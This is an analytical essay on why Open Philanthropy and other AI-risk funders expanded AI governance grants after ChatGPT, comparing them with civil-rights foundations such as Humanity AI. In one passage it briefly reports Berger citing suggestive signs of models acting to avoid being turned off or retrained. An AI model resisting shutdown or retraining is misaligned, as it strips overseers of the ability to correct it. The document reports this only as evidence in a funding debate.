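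The first three rows hardly change. Fifteen years from 2024 is 2039, slightly later than Karnofsky's 2036. Karnofsky gave a probability, while the 2024 request said only that harm was possible, but comparing the two texts doesn't show that the danger had come closer. In autumn 2023, Open Philanthropy wanted applicants for its governance jobs to be broadly sympathetic to the premises of its programme, and the four texts it gave as examples were all published between 2020 and 2022.

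The fourth row shows a real change of mind. In a paragraph he added the day after publication, Muehlhauser wrote that he thought the United States generally over-regulates, much as Karnofsky might have written in 2016. But he considered ambitious regulation justified for a technology when half of the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance that it would lead to something like human extinction. His figure matches a survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which 48 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. That survey was carried out in the summer of 2022, so even this reason for regulating predates ChatGPT.

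Muehlhauser explained little of his reasoning for each idea, so it isn't clear what overcame the earlier doubts. One of Karnofsky's objections would have weakened even without a new argument. He thought regulation was premature because the AI of 2016 posed few risks, and that reason applies less as AI systems become more dangerous.

Open Philanthropy's staff produced new arguments after ChatGPT. In 2023 Tom Davidson studied how long it would take AI to go from readily automating 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. If it takes a few years, legislators could not write rules in time once the change was under way and should prepare them beforehand, which is a good reason to fund policy work early. However, the study builds on forecasting work that Open Philanthropy published in 2020 and 2021, and Berger did not mention Davidson's study when he explained the expansion.

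Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025) gave three reasons for concentrating on the worst risks: markets neglect safety because it is a public good, competition gives developers a reason to invest too little in it, and governments and civil society have responded slowly. The first is a standard argument in economics, and the second resembles Karnofsky's 2016 warning that a race to deploy powerful systems could lead to carelessness. The third was a change for Open Philanthropy, since Karnofsky had worried in 2016 that governments would act too soon.

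### Where the main proposals came from

Proposals for governing AI had already been published when ChatGPT appeared. *AI policy ideas*, a reading list, opens with a 2020 paper on how developers could back up their safety claims and its 2021 sequel. Four later proposals are the most likely to be new.

Regulating AI through computing hardware is the most important of them, because it answers Karnofsky's other objection, that regulation would drive research abroad. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) made the case in detail. Developers train the largest models on thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that officials can find because they use so much electricity. Officials can also measure computing power. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm can share it. A few companies dominate key steps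 in making the chips, so a developer that moved abroad to avoid regulation would still need their products.

This argument is older than ChatGPT. Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang as one of the first to make it, in 2018. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, which showed that a government would use this kind of power. Much of the later work added details. GovAI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, written in 2023 for the White House science office, recommended that developers report training runs above a certain size and that sellers of computing power check the identity of very large customers.

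The hardware argument is a reason to fund AI governance because it implies that governance is more likely to succeed. A funder can accept it without supporting particular proposals for governments, such as a reporting rule or an international register of chips. Sastry and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which measures would be desirable. They also warned that better algorithms could weaken such controls, that some dangerous models need little computing power, and that badly designed controls could threaten privacy or concentrate power.

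Of the four, only commitments triggered by dangerous-capability tests clearly took shape after ChatGPT. In these commitments, a developer promises not to release a model without stronger safeguards if the model can, for instance, help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing if a safety-conscious rival came close to building human-level AI, but no test of OpenAI's own models would trigger that promise. Anthropic published the first full policy based on capability tests in September 2023. Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a set of answers to questions from job applicants and others, mentions that Karnofsky was working on such policies. The 2024 request listed them among the work Open Philanthropy might fund.

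People who disagree about the risk can still agree on the proposal. One person might put the chance that AI will soon be able to help make such a weapon at 80 per cent and another at 5 per cent. They will probably disagree about restricting AI today, but both can accept a rule that applies only if tests show that a model has this ability, since the sceptic expects never to need it. This also answers the objection that regulation is premature, but the proposal works only if the tests detect the danger in time. It is mainly meant for companies and governments, though it gives funders a reason to pay for the tests. It can't explain why Muehlhauser came to favour regulation, because his list appeared five months before Anthropic's policy.

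Licensing is harder to date. In April 2023, Muehlhauser recommended requiring a licence to develop the most capable models, but he wrote that none of his ideas was original. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by GovAI's Markus Anderljung and others, examined the idea three months later. The lawyer Andrew Tutt had proposed a similar idea in 2017: a federal agency that would approve some algorithms before anyone could sell them, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The focus on a handful of very capable general-purpose models seems to be new. In any case, licensing is a proposal for governments rather than a reason for philanthropists to enter the field, since someone who opposes licences may have just as much reason to fund research on alternatives.

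The fourth proposal is to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In 2019, Muehlhauser and Claire Zabel argued that people with information security skills could help reduce catastrophic risks, including those from AI, and that a shortage of them might hold back some research. That was a reason to fund training for such people. In 2023, Muehlhauser extended the concern to policy, proposing that governments require extra security for the most capable models.

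Open Philanthropy was slow to act on the idea. It had a good argument from its own staff for almost six years, but for part of that time nobody was clearly in charge of acting on it. Berger admitted in March 2025 that the funder had probably taken too long to hire dedicated staff for AI security, despite seeing early that the work mattered.

### Was GPT-4 evidence or publicity?

ChatGPT made the technology available to anyone, but it gave specialists little new evidence because OpenAI had already released similar models to software developers. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, gave them more. OpenAI reported that it scored in around the top 10 per cent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while the model behind ChatGPT had scored in around the bottom 10 per cent.

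Bayes' rule shows how such a result should change a forecast. Take Karnofsky's 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose a model as good as GPT-4 was three times as likely to appear by March 2023 if transformative AI is coming by 2036 as it was if it isn't. The new odds are:

(1 × 3) : 9 = 1 : 3

If seeing GPT-4 tripled a funder's estimate of the odds of transformative AI by 2036, from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, the probability rose from 10 to 25 per cent. A grant that helps only if transformative AI arrives by then is worth two and a half times as much, if nothing else has changed. Publicity alone would not change the odds, although it might make the grant more valuable by making politicians readier to listen. The factor of three is invented, but anyone who changed their forecast because of GPT-4 was implicitly using some such number.

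Many researchers did change theirs. AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences in 2022 and again in autumn 2023, when 2,778 responded. Katja Grace and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The table gives the year by which the respondents collectively saw a 50 per cent chance of each development:

| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
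|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines could fully take over every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

The first date moved 13 years closer in about a year, after moving only one year closer between 2016 and 2022. This is hard to explain without the new models. But the two rows also show how unreliable such forecasts are, because their dates are about 70 years apart even though occupations are made up of tasks. Karnofsky's complaint about off-the-cuff answers still applies. The survey may also partly reflect publicity, since researchers read the news.

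Cotra, the Open Philanthropy forecaster whose estimates probably mattered most to the funder, had already begun to expect transformative AI sooner before ChatGPT was released. In 2020 she estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a system, and her median date for its arrival was about 2050. By August 2022 she had moved it to about 2040. The new models mostly persuaded people who had been less worried, including Berger.

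A more capable model is evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, but much weaker evidence that it will be hard to control. Evidence about control came later. In March 2025 Berger described "suggestive (but not conclusive)" signs of dangers that researchers had long predicted, such as models acting to avoid being turned off or retrained. These signs may help justify the 2025 increase in grants, but they came too late to explain the decision to expand in 2023.

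The new evidence did not immediately increase funding for technical research either, although it supported that work at least as strongly as governance. In *New roles on my team*, Cotra (2023) estimated that she had recommended about as much funding for technical safety by October 2023 as in all of 2022, when the total was roughly $25 million. Her team had too few people to evaluate more grants. Berger later wrote that Open Philanthropy had also been too slow to recognise that AI progress was making technical research more worthwhile.

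Berger wrote in the March 2026 letter from Coefficient Giving that forecasters who expected human-level AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had, and that new models were reaching benchmarks far faster than most experts had forecast. He added that growth in the length of software tasks AI could complete seemed to be speeding up, and that METR, which measures this length, was running out of tasks hard enough for the newest models.

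Berger has also called Karnofsky's 2016 estimate very prescient. That is generous, because "at least 10 per cent" is compatible with almost any outcome. Still, the estimate was a better guide than assuming the question could wait. Coefficient Giving now has a team preparing for the possibility that transformative AI arrives very soon. Berger warned in a footnote to his letter that expecting recent trends to continue is also how investors create bubbles.

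## Did the funders help to create the political interest that then justified their grants?

Existential-risk funders probably did little to cause the burst of public attention to AI in 2023, but organisations they supported helped to shape how governments responded. When Berger explained why Open Philanthropy would spend more on catastrophic risks, he cited new legislation, international meetings and AI safety institutes as signs that AI policy had become more tractable. If Open Philanthropy's earlier grants helped to bring these about, it had helped to create the political opportunity that it gave as a reason for spending more.

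### Reverse causation

The simplest account of 2023 is that ChatGPT made politicians interested in AI, and their interest persuaded funders to give more. But funders had also spent years paying people who wanted to interest politicians in AI, and those people may have helped to create that interest. Both accounts could be partly true.

Suppose political interest rises by 10 points on some scale, and a funder gives an extra $5 million for each point, or $50 million in all. If outside events caused the whole rise, they account for all $50 million. If the funder's earlier grants caused 3 of the 10 points, outside events account for only $35 million, and the other $15 million results from decisions the funder made years before.

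If the funder helped to create the political interest, its later grants could still be justified, because a funder whose early grants are working has good reason to give more. But the later grants would then be the result of a successful strategy rather than a lucky opportunity, and the claim that the funder was only meeting demand from officials would be weaker.

Three events of 2023 can be used to test whether the funders helped to create this interest: the extinction statement, Biden's executive order and Britain's decision to hold a summit. Their dates rule out some of the possible links between them.

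| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 March | Matheny testifies to a Senate committee about AI |
| March | The Future of Life Institute calls for a pause in AI development |
| April | Open Philanthropy makes large grants to RAND and the Center for AI Safety; Britain announces its £100 million taskforce |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of three AI companies |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement |
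| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit |
| 19 September | Alstott testifies to a Senate subcommittee |
| 30 October | Biden signs the executive order |

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's statement placed the danger of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*. Hundreds of prominent people signed the statement, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

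Open Philanthropy had committed nearly $9.2 million to the centre in the previous six months, including about $4 million in April. It knew it was paying for advocacy, because its record of the later exit grant, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, lists advocacy among the centre's activities. But the April grant was general support, and a one-sentence statement costs very little. The money paid for an organisation with enough staff and contacts to collect the signatures.

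Politicians noticed the statement. Sunak told the public within a day or so that his government was looking carefully at the danger, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual speech to the European Parliament that September. A policy that the statement caused is much harder to find. Britain had announced its taskforce a month before the statement, and Sunak had already discussed "existential threats" with the company heads.

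Before the statement, the Future of Life Institute had used its March letter to ask AI companies to pause their largest experiments for six months. It also asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter made headlines too, so the danger would have been in the news that spring even if the Center for AI Safety had not existed. The centre's own contribution was a sentence mild enough for the heads of the three leading companies to sign, when none of them had signed the letter.

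The letter is weaker evidence that the danger would have been in the news without any existential-risk funders. Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and the institute's huge cryptocurrency donation came from a donor who shared its fears. The danger may have been in the news that spring even without Open Philanthropy, but this is less likely without any of the donors who shared Open Philanthropy's concerns.

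### RAND and the executive order

The executive order is the clearest case of a grantee influencing a government. Days before Biden signed it, Matheny said openly that RAND had helped the White House to draft it. Politico reported in December 2023 that Alstott and others at RAND had supplied "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in Section 4, which covers the safety of powerful models. A RAND spokesperson described a smaller role, saying that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. These accounts appear in Cruz's letter to RAND, published by the Senate Commerce Committee. Cruz is hostile to RAND and accused the spokesperson of trying to minimise its work, but they disagree only about how much RAND contributed.

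Cruz's claim that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations is too strong. The table compares the order's provisions with the proposals Alstott (2023) made to the subcommittee in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*.

| Alstott's proposal | The order |
|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters must report them, secure them and identify customers who run very large computations | Required reports on large clusters, and told the Commerce Department to propose rules on foreign customers of cloud companies |
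| Developers must protect powerful models from theft, perhaps those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Used the 10²⁶ threshold, but required developers only to report their security measures |
| Independent assessors must review these models, and unsafe ones could be held back | Required developers to report the results of their own tests |
| Companies and government can share safety problems in a legal "safe harbor" | No clear equivalent |
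| Companies that make synthetic genes must identify their customers | Told officials to write screening standards that include checks on customers |
| Longer pieces of synthetic genetic material must be screened for danger | Told officials to write screening standards, and bound federally funded researchers to buy from companies that follow them |

The order covers most of Alstott's subjects, but it often replaces a duty to do something with a duty to report on it. Alstott compared the independent reviews he proposed to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches, but the order gave nobody that kind of authority over AI models.

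The most striking match between Alstott's testimony and Biden's order is the threshold of 10²⁶. Alstott described this as several times more computing than any AI system had yet used, so a rule with that threshold would affect no existing model. RAND may have suggested the figure to the White House, but Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, so he may instead have been recommending a figure that was already in a draft. Either way, the match is good evidence that RAND and the White House were exchanging ideas.

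It is also uncertain whether RAND needed Open Philanthropy's money to have this influence. The $10.5 million gift that Good Ventures recorded came in October 2023, too late to have paid for much of the drafting, but the $5.5 million from April could have paid for some of it. RAND has a policy of disclosing who pays for its published research, but Alstott's testimony is marked as not being a research publication and names no funder.

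Matheny and Alstott hardly needed a donor to introduce them to officials. Both had worked in the White House under Biden, and RAND has advised the government for 75 years. Matheny (2023) had also warned senators in March, before the first gift, that AI could help people design biological weapons, and urged them to create a framework for regulating AI. The gift therefore did not give him these views, though it may have paid for more people to turn them into usable text.

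Open Philanthropy's older grant to CSET may have mattered more. According to documents obtained by the Washington Examiner, Matheny hired Benjamin Buchanan from CSET while Matheny was at the White House in 2021 and 2022, and asked him to help write the administration's AI policies. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it each month, so Open Philanthropy was not paying for his time in government. But it had provided almost all the money for CSET, where Matheny and Buchanan had worked together.

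Buchanan became one of the main architects of Biden's restrictions on exports of advanced chips, which began in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Former staff of a grantee were therefore already helping to make AI policy when the public was paying little attention to it. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

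Critics have made much larger claims. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accused the administration of an "open-door policy" for effective altruist think tanks and blamed those think tanks for casting AI as a new arms race. If that is right, the grants had an effect that Open Philanthropy did not want. It had funded CSET partly because it thought security officials already cared too much about technological superiority. A donor that funds a think tank may have little control over the advice its former staff give.

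The order also included much that existential-risk funders had not asked for. It discusses discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare, and builds on the earlier blueprint for an AI bill of rights. RAND's influence was probably greatest on one section of a long document, and other groups shaped the rest.

### Britain's decision to hold a summit

The idea of a British AI summit was five years old when Sunak adopted it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that a House of Lords committee suggested in 2018 that one be held in London by the end of 2019. The committee was thinking of ethics and considered AI's real risks "far more mundane" than superintelligence. As late as July 2022, the government wanted regulators to focus on high-risk concerns rather than "hypothetical" ones.

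Less than a year later, Sunak was talking about extinction. Ritchie and his co-authors think ChatGPT made existing worries about the government's light-touch approach urgent. All three work at GovAI, which Open Philanthropy had supported for years, so they had no obvious reason to understate the grantees' role.

They also report that the heads of AI companies urged Sunak to lead a summit. The official summary of his meeting with them, reproduced in the online post *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, lists risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". He announced the summit two weeks after the meeting. The timing is consistent with the companies having persuaded him, although he may have planned a summit before he met them.

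Nobody has documented which of Sunak's advisers argued for the summit, or whether a philanthropist had ever paid them. The best-known people involved took up their posts after he had announced it, so in those roles they could influence its agenda but not the decision to hold it. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became head of the AI taskforce later in June. In August Sunak chose another investor, Matt Clifford, and a former diplomat, Jonathan Black, to lead the preparations.

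Berger credited grantees with contributing to the summit but did not say how. In *Why the UK AI Safety Summit will fail to be meaningful*, Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute went further, arguing that the views of the effective altruism movement had found strong support among Sunak and his advisers. McBride saw this as one reason the summit would achieve little. Critics on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2023) objected that the summit's idea of safety ignored people who had already lost state benefits because of faulty AI.

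The critics were right about the summit's emphasis, but Sunak could have come to share the movement's fears without learning them from its grantees. He had just heard about existential threats from three people who were building the technology, and newspapers were covering the subject heavily.

Sunak also had political reasons for holding a summit. Since leaving the EU, Britain had been looking for ways to lead on technology, and a summit would bring important guests. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, an article for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, Gill called the invitation to world leaders "a big play by the prime minister". The summit's successes included attracting US vice-president Kamala Harris and von der Leyen, though Gill doubted that voters would notice.

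### Berger's claim about speed

In his March 2024 review, Berger wrote that without Open Philanthropy's work to build the field, fewer people with AI experience would have been ready to help, and policymakers "would have been slower to act". He had reason to believe and say this, because the claim made eight years of speculative grants look wise and supported his case for spending more. But he also had a reason to understate Open Philanthropy's role, because the same review responded to complaints that the organization had too much influence.

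The first half of his claim is well supported. CSET, GovAI and RAND all had people ready to advise governments in 2023, and Open Philanthropy had paid to recruit or train many of them. The second half is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The White House might have issued a similar order six months later, or other specialists might have written Section 4 just as quickly. The order's reporting rules relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that government lawyers already knew well.

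Berger also admitted that Open Philanthropy was surprised by how interested the public became. A funder that had planned to alarm the public would presumably have expected that interest. The surprise fits the idea that the grants mainly prepared experts for a rise in public interest that something else caused, though it does not show that the grants had no effect on public opinion.

### What would have happened without the grants

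The rival explanation is that ChatGPT's popularity, warnings from scientists and company heads, and competition between states would have produced much the same interest without the funders. Each of these causes has some history independent of Open Philanthropy.

Scientists had warned about AI for years. Stephen Hawking published one warning in 2014 with the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, among others. Russell therefore held his views before Open Philanthropy, which made its first AI grants in 2015, gave millions of dollars to his research centre at Berkeley. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

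Rivalry with China is older than ChatGPT too. The first Trump administration tightened restrictions on Chinese technology companies between 2018 and 2020. In 2021 a commission created by Congress and led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt warned that the United States was not ready to "defend or compete in the AI era". It recommended a cautious approach to regulation, so rivalry alone could have led to more spending on AI and fewer rules.

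The company heads are harder to separate from the funders as a cause of the political interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* pointed out that he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. When leaders of these companies told Sunak about existential threats, they were expressing fears that circulated among a fairly small group of AI developers and philanthropists.

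The sociologist Sheila Jasanoff calls such widely shared pictures of the future sociotechnical imaginaries, and *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) applies the idea to AI. According to the paper, a vision of risk can steer both regulation and funding priorities. Politicians and philanthropists might therefore move in the same direction because they had absorbed the same story, without either group persuading the other. This story was available to politicians by 2019, when Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, warned the United Nations about "pink-eyed terminators", an image that probably did not come from a think tank.

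*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) provides a more direct test. It covers opinion articles published in Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. The researchers found 318 that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three academics then classified each article by whether its main argument concerned a present risk, a long-term or existential risk, or no risk.

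The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. Academics wrote 31 of the 74, more than any other group, and politicians wrote 14. Only 11 articles were about long-term risk. Academics wrote eight of these, people in industry wrote one, and the two groups co-wrote the other two. Neither politicians nor people from nonprofits wrote any. A single author wrote all four of the long-term articles by mathematicians.

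These results fit the view that ChatGPT created the attention. If funded advocacy groups had been driving the Swedish debate, some of those articles should have come from nonprofits. But the study did not look at who paid the academics, and a sample of 74 opinion articles cannot show what ministers heard in private. The study also covers a country that has had little part in building the most advanced AI.

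Attention to AI also surged in Sweden, but the biggest increase was in articles about present risks such as bias and unreliable policing software. When the EU published plans to regulate AI in February 2020, its main concerns likewise included data protection and fundamental rights. Catastrophic risk was much more prominent in Biden's order and at Bletchley Park, and existential-risk funders had spent most of their policy money in Washington and Britain.

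The funders may therefore have had more influence on which dangers governments worried about than on whether they worried at all. But the companies whose leaders spoke of extinction are also based mainly in the United States and Britain. To separate the funders' influence from the companies', a researcher would need a country exposed to only one of them.

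## Did foundations with other concerns expand at the same time?

Several large American foundations that care mainly about civil rights, jobs and democracy also announced large sums for AI after ChatGPT, first in November 2023 and again in October 2025. They are a useful comparison because their concerns do not start from the danger of human extinction. If their AI giving grew when existential-risk funders' giving did, both groups were probably responding to something in common, such as public attention to AI. If it did not, an argument specific to existential-risk funders would better explain the growth in their giving. The evidence of growth is weak for 2023, when the foundations were already spending most of the money they announced, and somewhat stronger for 2025.

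### The $200 million of November 2023

On 1 November 2023, as the Bletchley summit opened, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the first commitment, of more than $200 million from ten foundations for AI work in the public interest (White House, *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives*, 2023). The ten were the Ford, Heising-Simons, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla and Packard foundations, Democracy Fund, Omidyar Network, Open Society Foundations and the Wallace Global Fund.

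The foundations agreed to coordinate their grants in five areas Harris had identified: protecting democracy and rights, using AI for the public good, helping workers, making AI companies more accountable, and developing international rules. Their joint statement, in the Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*, lists racial and economic bias, election disinformation and monopoly among the problems they were working on. It mentions threats to national and international security, but not extinction.

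The members gave different impressions of whether the money was new. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Joins Philanthropic Coalition, Vice President Harris to Support Public Interest AI* (2023) described the coalition as planning to invest $200 million, while MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* described the members as "already investing" more than that. MacArthur's version is more convincing because the joint statement presents the projects as ongoing work that built on years of investment. *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* (Beasley, 2023) also reported that the foundations had invested the $200 million so far and had not said how much more they would give.

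The joint statement does not give each foundation's share or the period the total covers. In *Philanthropies Launch $200 Million Initiative to Support Responsible Use and Innovation* (Cino and Perkins, 2023), Heising-Simons gave a partial figure of just over $3 million, awarded in 2023 by its technology and society fund to grantees including the Algorithmic Justice League and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). An equal share of the $200 million would be $20 million, so either other members gave far more or the total covers several years, perhaps including some before ChatGPT.

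Politics therefore explains the announcement better than it explains the funding. Harris supplied the priorities, and the Kapor Foundation intended the effort to work alongside the executive order Biden had signed two days earlier. A Ford spokesperson told Beasley that the foundation hoped to attract more funders and persuade them to give multiyear general support.

### The $500 million of October 2025

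Ten foundations launched Humanity AI on 14 October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years. Omidyar Network co-chairs it with MacArthur, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025). Ford, Kapor, Mozilla and Packard also came from the 2023 group. The other four were the Doris Duke, Lumina and Mellon foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. Lumina normally funds education and Mellon the humanities, so interest in AI had spread to foundations with different specialities.

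The coalition wants the public, and not only a few technology companies, to decide how AI develops. Each member must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* gives driverless cars and automated lending decisions as examples of security issues. Existential-risk funders would more often use "security" to refer to bioweapons or stolen models.

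The pledge averages $100 million a year, or $10 million for each founding member. It is unclear whether that is an increase, because the period covered by the 2023 figure is unknown. If the earlier $200 million covered two years, the foundations were already spending $100 million a year and the annual rate has not changed. If it covered five years, they were spending $40 million a year, and the new pledge is two and a half times that rate. The comparison is also rough because four of the ten members are different.

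MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* calls the whole $500 million "new investments". But a new grant isn't necessarily extra money, since a foundation that renews its support every two years makes a new grant each time. The Associated Press' *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence with $500 million* uses "new money" only for a pooled fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages. The rest of the pledge consists of "aligned" grants, which each foundation makes itself.

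Aligned grants can include money that a foundation was already giving. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, told the Associated Press that the foundation was increasing its grant to the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalists, as part of Humanity AI. If a grant rises from $600,000 to $1 million, the coalition can count the full $1 million towards its total, although the recipient gets only $400,000 more than before. MacArthur also started a programme on AI and the workforce and began looking for a director, which is better evidence of expansion.

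### Humanity AI's grants up to 2026

MacArthur's first aligned grants came to $10 million. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, received $2 million for work on national security. The Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics each received $2 million. The remaining $4 million went to five organisations, including $1 million to New America, a Washington think tank, for an international dialogue on AI and geopolitics.

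The pooled fund awarded its first $8 million in May 2026, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Of this, $3 million is for a project, led by the research institute Data & Society, that will bring people together in public libraries to discuss how their communities should use AI. Ten other organisations received $500,000 each. One was DAIR, which Heising-Simons was already funding in 2023. Another was the Partnership on AI (2026), whose work includes finding ways to assess AI agents as early in their development as possible.

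The "more than $18 million" in Ford's title includes $10 million that Humanity AI had not yet awarded. Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for that money in September, with a deadline of 21 October. Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million, and projects must be led by the people AI affects, such as workers, teachers or artists. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) excludes projects that consist mainly of research, which would rule out much of what existential-risk funders support.

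MacArthur's aligned grants and the first pooled grants add up to $18 million, or 3.6 per cent of the five-year pledge. The total is probably much higher, because this figure excludes aligned grants by the other nine members. The pooled fund also started slowly. Its first executive director, Beth Goldberg, arrived in July 2026, nine months after the launch, according to Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026). Open Philanthropy was also short of staff in 2023, so both groups could decide to expand well before making the grants.

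Other foundations spent heavily on AI in these years, but not mainly on governance. In July 2025 a group including the Gates Foundation and Ballmer Group promised $1 billion over 15 years, about $67 million a year, for AI tools to help people such as public defenders and parole officers. MacArthur also joined governments and technology companies in Current AI, a partnership that began with $400 million and aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years. MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI* lists better access to data among the partnership's priorities. Adding such sums to Humanity AI's would greatly overstate the growth in governance funding.

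### The AI Safety Fund

Philanthropists from both groups paid for the AI Safety Fund alongside companies. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the philanthropists as Packard, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. The forum, an industry body that the four companies founded, published only a combined figure of more than $10 million, so outsiders cannot tell how much was charitable money.

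The fund made its first grants in April 2024 and announced more recipients in December 2025. Its money had to last more than two years, and what remains is for narrowly defined projects.

The fund has become less independent. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, ran it until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. Since then the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, has managed the money directly, paying outsiders to study the risks of its members' models. A researcher who finds an embarrassing flaw might reasonably worry about the next grant, even if nobody at the forum would hold it against them.

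### What each group pays for

Both groups fund research, advocacy and international meetings, but usually for different ends.

| | Foundations with other concerns | Existential-risk funders |
|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Discrimination, job losses, damage to democracy, corporate power | Extinction, loss of control over AI, engineered pandemics |
| Typical recipients | AI Now, Data & Society, DAIR | GovAI, RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) |
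| Tests of AI systems | Whether a system is fair and works as intended | Whether a model could help with an attack or escape control |
| International work | Rules that protect rights, with a say for civil society | Limits on dangerous AI, and ways to verify them |

The grants also differ in size. In 2025, Open Philanthropy granted IAPS $11.5 million over two years, more than Humanity AI's pooled fund granted in its whole first round. AI Now received $2.5 million from MacArthur and the pooled fund together.

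The groups disagree most plainly about open models. Humanity AI's open call favours projects that use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, over projects that use closed ones. Luke Muehlhauser wanted governments to require strict security for the weights of the most capable models. A teachers' union could build a project on a weaker open model without conflicting with Muehlhauser's proposal, but the two aims would conflict if a developer planned to release the weights of a very dangerous model.

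They have more in common on testing and accountability. A law that gave independent auditors access to companies' models could serve both a civil rights group looking for bias and a biosecurity researcher checking whether the models give help with pathogens. The White House gave the American institute that Harris announced the job of both evaluating dangerous capabilities and writing guidance on algorithmic discrimination. In Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023), the organization's Michele Jawando welcomed the initiative as a way to steer AI away from "both current and extreme harms".

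Packard is the clearest link between the groups. It joined both coalitions, helped pay for the AI Safety Fund alongside Tallinn, and supported the Safe AI Forum and the Horizon Institute, which also received money from Open Philanthropy. Brookings has also benefited from both groups, hosting two fellows from the programme that Open Philanthropy started and later receiving MacArthur's $2 million.

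Some of the groups' members now campaign together. Omidyar Network and the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, sit on the steering committee of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than 50 organisations. Another member is the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, which Open Philanthropy paid to set up. The coalition aims to coordinate AI policy among "middle powers", meaning countries other than the United States and China. In 2026, two existential-risk funders offered about $10 million for research and other projects on the same subject, according to Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*. Membership of the alliance suggests that its members see some of the same policies as useful, though it does not prove that they fund one another.

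### Did the two groups expand for the same reason?

Neither existential-risk funders nor other foundations clearly expanded in 2023. Open Philanthropy hardly increased its grants that year, and the ten foundations mostly put a joint label on work they were already funding. The main exception is the large rise in Tallinn's giving. By 2025, existential-risk funders were giving much more, and other foundations had made a larger and more definite pledge. The timing therefore matches better in 2025 than in the months after ChatGPT's release.

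Humanity AI's members gave reasons that had little to do with extinction. Jawando told the Associated Press that technology companies had great influence and that the Trump administration was removing regulations, so civil society needed more money and cooperation. In announcing the 2026 grants, the Ford Foundation cited a Pew survey from June 2025 in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. These reasons suggest that public concern and the spread of AI itself were shared causes of the growth in funding. They fit poorly with the theory that funders respond to welcoming governments, since Jawando wanted more money partly because the federal government was regulating less.

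However, the two groups could have grown together without a shared cause, since each knows what the other is doing and can respond. In October 2023, critics complained that fellows backed by existential-risk funders drew attention away from present harms. If a new argument persuaded those funders to add $100 million, for example, other foundations might add $40 million to stop them from dominating the debate. Both totals would rise, even though the argument had persuaded only the first group. No foundation has said it expanded to counter existential-risk funders, though Humanity AI's members say they want to counter the influence of technology companies.

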